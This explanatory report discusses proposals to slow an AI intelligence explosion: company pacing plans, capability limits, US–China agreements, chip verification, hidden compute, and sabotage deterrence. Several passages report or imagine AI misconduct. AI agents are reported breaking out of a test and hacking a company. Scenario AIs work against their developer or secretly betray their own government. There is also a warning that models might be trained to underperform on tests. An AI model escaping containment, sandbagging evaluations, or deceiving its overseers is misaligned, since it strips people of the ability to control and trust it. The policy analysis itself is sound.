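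Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek wider agreement. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

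In the table's first case, a company would have to cut its computing power for research by about 30% to make the ten doublings take one year longer, and by almost half to make them take two years longer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to admit evaluators and said that companies needn't wait for new laws. OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. These delays hurt the company, but they may hardly slow the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research, because researchers can keep experimenting while a run waits.

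Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. If he is right, the slowdown would make AI progress less visible without changing its pace.

In November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. At the end of the month, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

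Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about ten, and a better model has a lower one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that using the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

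That warning matters especially for an intelligence explosion, because a limit that mainly restrained initial training could shift research into the shorter rounds of later training. Testing models on AI research tasks would measure the relevant ability more directly, but the AI Futures Project warns that companies might train their models to do badly on such tests.

### Votes against data centres

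Some limits on AI come from concerns unrelated to an intelligence explosion. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

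These votes could slow the growth in chips, but a software intelligence explosion could still happen on existing chips. If growth in computing power supplies half of AI progress and local opposition reduces that growth by a tenth, overall progress would slow by only 5%, and by less if companies found other sites. A shortage of data centres would also affect hospitals and businesses that use AI, whereas a limit on research might not reduce their computing power.

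### The case against slowing down

Limits on research would give governments power over some of the world's most valuable companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every developer except a favoured one. The AI Futures Project considers its risk limit the easiest to abuse, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Requiring every company to give 70% of its computing power to customers leaves less room for favouritism. The US government can already intervene against individual companies. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

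Other critics distrust the companies. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking a monopoly while pretending to serve the public, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada "yavaşlama" çağrıları ABD'de tartışmaya neden oldu*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant firms should set the rules for everyone. Their concern is reasonable if the leaders write the standards, because large companies can more easily afford costly audits. It applies less strongly to a rule that makes the leaders give up most of their research computing power.

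Delay also harms people who need new treatments. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, some people will die because a cure comes a year later. The AI Futures Project's rules would reduce this harm by leaving existing models available to doctors and scientists, but they would still postpone advances that require better models.

The evidence may also be too weak to justify such a cost. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they find the next steps in the argument less clear. They prefer measures that would be useful either way. They recommend, for example, that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in the United States.

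The most common objection in Washington is that slowing down would help China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said he would not rush through a law that gave China an advantage, and Senator John Cornyn said that America's adversaries would not slow down. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because it would have fewer new models and ideas to copy. It adds that, because security is so weak, racing ahead might give China a superhuman system almost at once, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security.

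However, a one-year lead leaves little room to slow down. In the table's first case, American companies would use up the whole year over ten doublings if they cut their research computing power by 30%. With a deeper cut, they would probably lose the lead unless China slowed down too.

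## How international agreement and compliance would change the pace

If China slowed down too, American companies could slow down by much more than their lead allows. The time gained would depend on when the two governments reached an agreement, what it limited and whether either side could cheat. The AI Futures Project has written scenarios in which governments make different choices, and in one of them superintelligence arrives about twelve years later than in the others.

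### What the scenarios assume about governments

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials at the leading American company votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that does much of the company's research and may be working against it. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the company keeps using Agent-4. China, about three months behind by November, offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. Nothing limits research after that, and by mid-2028 the company's AI is far beyond the best people in every field.

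In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the company shuts down Agent-4, which had made AI research 70 times as fast, and replaces it with a more transparent model that makes it only 20 times as fast. The company's lead shrinks, so in November the government makes five American rivals sell it most of their chips, but the lead is gone by December. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint halt, a shared research project and an international inspectorate, but the talks fail because neither side trusts the other to comply. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. That summer, the two countries agree on a treaty negotiated by their AI systems, and China's AI secretly betrays its own government in the process.

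In the slowdown ending, the treaty comes about three months after superintelligence, so this ending is not an example of a treaty slowing an intelligence explosion. The company's own decision delays superintelligence by roughly five months at most, measured from when a comparable system first appears in the race ending.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation instead of a forecast. Its proposal, called Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), and *A short summary of AI 2040* adds some details:

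1. The United States and China declare their chips, and the whole world pauses new training runs.
2. The two governments move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other.
3. Companies resume training, but they must publish their algorithms and stay below a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling together.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. Those AI systems spend years on safety research.
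5. Around 2040, once people are confident that they can trust the AI systems, development continues to superintelligence.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | nobody | one company's committee, then the US and China after superintelligence | the US and China, then other countries |
| What they limit | nothing | which model does the research | chips, training, capability and secret research |
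| How they check | no checks | safety researchers, then chips that run only approved AI | chip tracing, audited data centres and open research |
| Superintelligence | by mid-2028 | April 2028 | 2040 |

Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Even at that slower pace, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

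The ten-year delay is partly an assumption. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while China acts as the authors think it really would. They expect China to agree because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. This is sensible, but it would no longer apply if China caught up, and the American lead also gives American leaders less reason to sign.

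*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement that would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The paper accepts that this would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a full pause but thinks it would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Choosing between the two plans requires guessing how long a treaty can last and whether more capable AI would help much with safety research in the meantime.

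### How states could check compliance

Advanced AI chips are the easiest thing to count because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. Inspectors could compare production records with sales records and then with the chips in each data centre. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way.

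Experience with export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 450 chips, a very small share of Epoch AI's estimate.

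Enforcement has also been weak. In June, the American think tank FDD (2026) reported that new US guidance let firms that had bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. Enforcement could be better under a treaty because China would have to open its own records, but if China planned to cheat, it would hide the most important ones.

Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. The simplest rule would be to keep them switched off, which an inspector could confirm by looking. This would also stop hospitals and businesses from using AI, so a more practical rule might let companies run existing models but not train new ones. The operator would keep a sealed record of each job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of jobs on machines they trusted. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 would give a 95% chance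 of finding at least one false record.

Records of chip use are only enough for inspectors if they cover every chip. A company could keep perfect records for nine tenths of its chips and use the rest for secret research, so inspectors would also need independent measurements of how busy the chips were, which monitoring devices attached to the chips could provide. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe sealing each chip and its monitor in a tamper-resistant box, with both countries helping to design the devices and supervising their installation. Ideally, the devices would confirm that a job was allowed without revealing the company's data or methods.

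Finding undeclared data centres is a separate task, mostly for satellites and spies. *AI 2040* imagines a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. That many H100s would draw about 350 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city, although newer chips need less electricity for the same work.

People are another source of evidence. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 from an insider's leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a secret project has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that someone exposes it within ten years is then 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. Automation therefore makes whistleblowing less useful, because a project whose researchers are AI systems needs fewer people who could expose it.

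Governments can already check compliance partly through satellites, spies and sales records, and they have decades of experience with nuclear inspections. Technology for monitoring what happens inside an AI data centre does not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. Alexander expects it to take one to two years to prepare, and installing it everywhere would take longer. Another option in *AI 2027* is to use lie detectors on government leaders, but detectors reliable enough for this may never exist. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools before they need them.

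### How far a secret project could get

Inspectors would probably miss some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began hiding chips a year before the deal, the hidden chips could make up between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) quote this estimate.

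The following illustration shows what such a project could do. It assumes that λ is 1, so doubling research effort doubles the pace, and that labour and experiment compute count equally, with an elasticity of 1 between them. The pace of the secret project, as a share of the pace with all the world's research chips and staff, is then

√(share of compute × share of labour)

Suppose the project has 1% of the compute but somehow has as many researchers as everyone else combined. Its pace is √(0.01 × 1), or a tenth of the full pace. Once AI does the research, the labour also has to run on the hidden chips. The project then has 1% of the labour too, and its pace falls to √(0.01 × 0.01), or 1% of the full pace.

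The last three columns show how much an automated project would achieve while an agreement lasts, measured in months of progress at the full pace.

| Hidden share of compute | Pace with equal human staff | Pace with automated staff | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.06 months | 0.12 months | 0.24 months |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
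| 1.5% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 5% | 22% | 5% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

On these assumptions, automation makes cheating much less productive. A smaller λ would help the cheater, because a small project wastes less effort on duplicated work than a large one. If λ were 0.8, an automated project with 1% of the chips would run at 2.5% of the full pace.

The comparison also overstates how much the agreement would slow a secret project, because no company has all the world's research chips. If the leading company would have had a fifth of them without a deal, a secret project with 1% would progress at a twentieth of that company's pace. In *AI 2040*'s default path, which has no deal, superintelligence comes only two months after AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. If the leading company would need those two months to reach superintelligence,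 a secret project that stole the expert-level model would need 40 months with 1% of the world's chips, or eight months with 5%.

Stolen models are therefore much more dangerous than hidden chips alone. This is one reason the AI Futures Project's plan keeps the weights of leading models secret, even though it requires companies to publish their algorithms.

### Why a fixed limit on chips weakens

A secret project can use any software advance that others publish or that its spies steal, as well as its own. Each advance makes its hidden chips more useful.

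The same problem affects legal projects. Suppose an agreement limits the computing power of every training run, and software efficiency triples each year. After five years, a run at the limit would be equivalent to one that used 243 times as much computing power at the start. To keep capability constant, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and eventually the limit would cover machines in ordinary universities.

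The table estimates how long hidden chips would take to match the effective training compute that all the world's research chips had when the agreement began. It assumes that the secret project can use every software advance and that its chips keep working.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | 0.1% hidden | 1% hidden | 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
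| 10-fold | 3 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |

With software improving threefold a year, an agreement would become dangerous after about four years if 1% of chips were hidden. To last a decade, the agreement would also have to slow software progress.

Plan A does this by restricting which new algorithms companies may use, while letting the legal stock of chips grow. The reasoning is that algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't. If the legal stock grew tenfold while the hidden stock stayed the same, a hidden share of 1% of chips would shrink to about 0.1%.

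According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much software progress the agreement can prevent. Inspectors would find software progress harder to track than chips, because a good idea may be a few lines of code that a researcher remembers.

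### The case that an agreement would fail

Plan A's way of containing cheaters would make the agreement's collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable buildings. The world would have far more chips than when the agreement began, and only rules would prevent anyone from using them for an intelligence explosion. The illustration above implies that if the stock of research chips had grown tenfold, an explosion could take about five weeks instead of a year.

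Unused software adds to the danger. Davidson points out that companies would publish new algorithms even if regulators considered them too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could then adopt all of them almost at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion.

Arms control has a mixed record. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran less than three years after joining it. An AI agreement might be harder to maintain because the reward for breaking it would grow every year. Each government would also have a reason to leave first, since the other might be about to leave.

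The AI Futures Project proposes an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could quickly threaten the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them rather than lose them to its rival. Neither country could then use those chips to race ahead.

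This is clever, but the whole plan would depend on it. Both governments would have to place some of their most valuable property within a rival's reach, then destroy it in a crisis. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports Larsen's own conclusion that building more data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both verification and chip destruction are reliable.

Larsen is open to an agreement that mainly limits chips instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce and would leave less for a defector to use. But it would also make cheating more effective. If governments cut the legal stock of research chips to a tenth, a secret project with 1% of the original stock would have about a tenth as many chips as everyone else combined. Allowing more legal chips would make hidden ones less important, but it would also tend to make a collapse of the agreement more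 dangerous.

Supporters also reply that an agreement doesn't need perfect compliance. Leading companies already do secret research with many more chips than a hidden project would have, so even an agreement that some projects evade could slow the fastest developers. This argument is convincing for an agreement of a few years, because a project with 1% of the chips would achieve little in that time unless it stole a very capable model. It is much less convincing for an agreement of a decade or more, because leaked software could make up for the missing chips, and if the agreement collapsed, a much faster intelligence explosion could follow.

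### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also slow one another down without a treaty. *AI 2027*'s own summary predicts that an international race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. A country that expected to lose might try to stop its rival first.

A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would turn this danger into a deterrent. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no country would try. Supporters think the threat already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

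Sabotage could slow AI progress. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow Chinese research by 40% in early 2028, so a year's progress would take 20 months, but China still has superhuman AI by June. To prevent an explosion rather than delay it, a country would have to keep attacking successfully while its target repaired the damage and improved its defences.

Critics doubt that governments would know when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, a software intelligence explosion could happen in data centres that were already running, with no obvious change from outside. If research were going ten times as fast as today and a spy agency took three months to confirm it, the rival would already have made what would be 30 months of progress at today's pace. Attacking earlier, on weaker evidence, could start a war over an ordinary training run.

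The threat could also make verification harder, because a government that feared attack would have good reason to hide its data centres. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. Deterrence would be safer alongside an agreement, because inspections would give both sides better evidence of violations and a way to ask about them before attacking.

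### Where governments stand

In the most prominent new proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

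These principles would not by themselves slow an intelligence explosion. A company could report every incident, let in independent inspectors and still automate its research as fast as possible. The compact could help indirectly if it gave governments a shared definition of a serious incident and got them used to outside checks. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British law, so Britain may not have strict rules of its own as an example.

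American policy has focused on staying ahead. Anthropic notes that many people in Congress and the Trump administration support export controls and measures against distillation, and hopes that such policies will give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, a larger American lead might make China more willing to accept a deal, but the United States would also have to be willing.

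China has been more supportive of international institutions, at least in public. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, though supporting such an organisation is a much smaller concession than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres. China has also been tightening control over its own technology. In October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

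The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was easier to reach than Plan A would be, because it included no inspections and didn't require either country to give up any chips.

Any agreement on automated research may also have to come soon. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* recommends that it begin at least a year before the Automated Coder milestone, because secret projects become much more dangerous once AI can do that much of the research. Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the latest start date was November 2026. Under Lifland's, it is January 2029, which would leave time to build the monitoring technology but little time to negotiate first.
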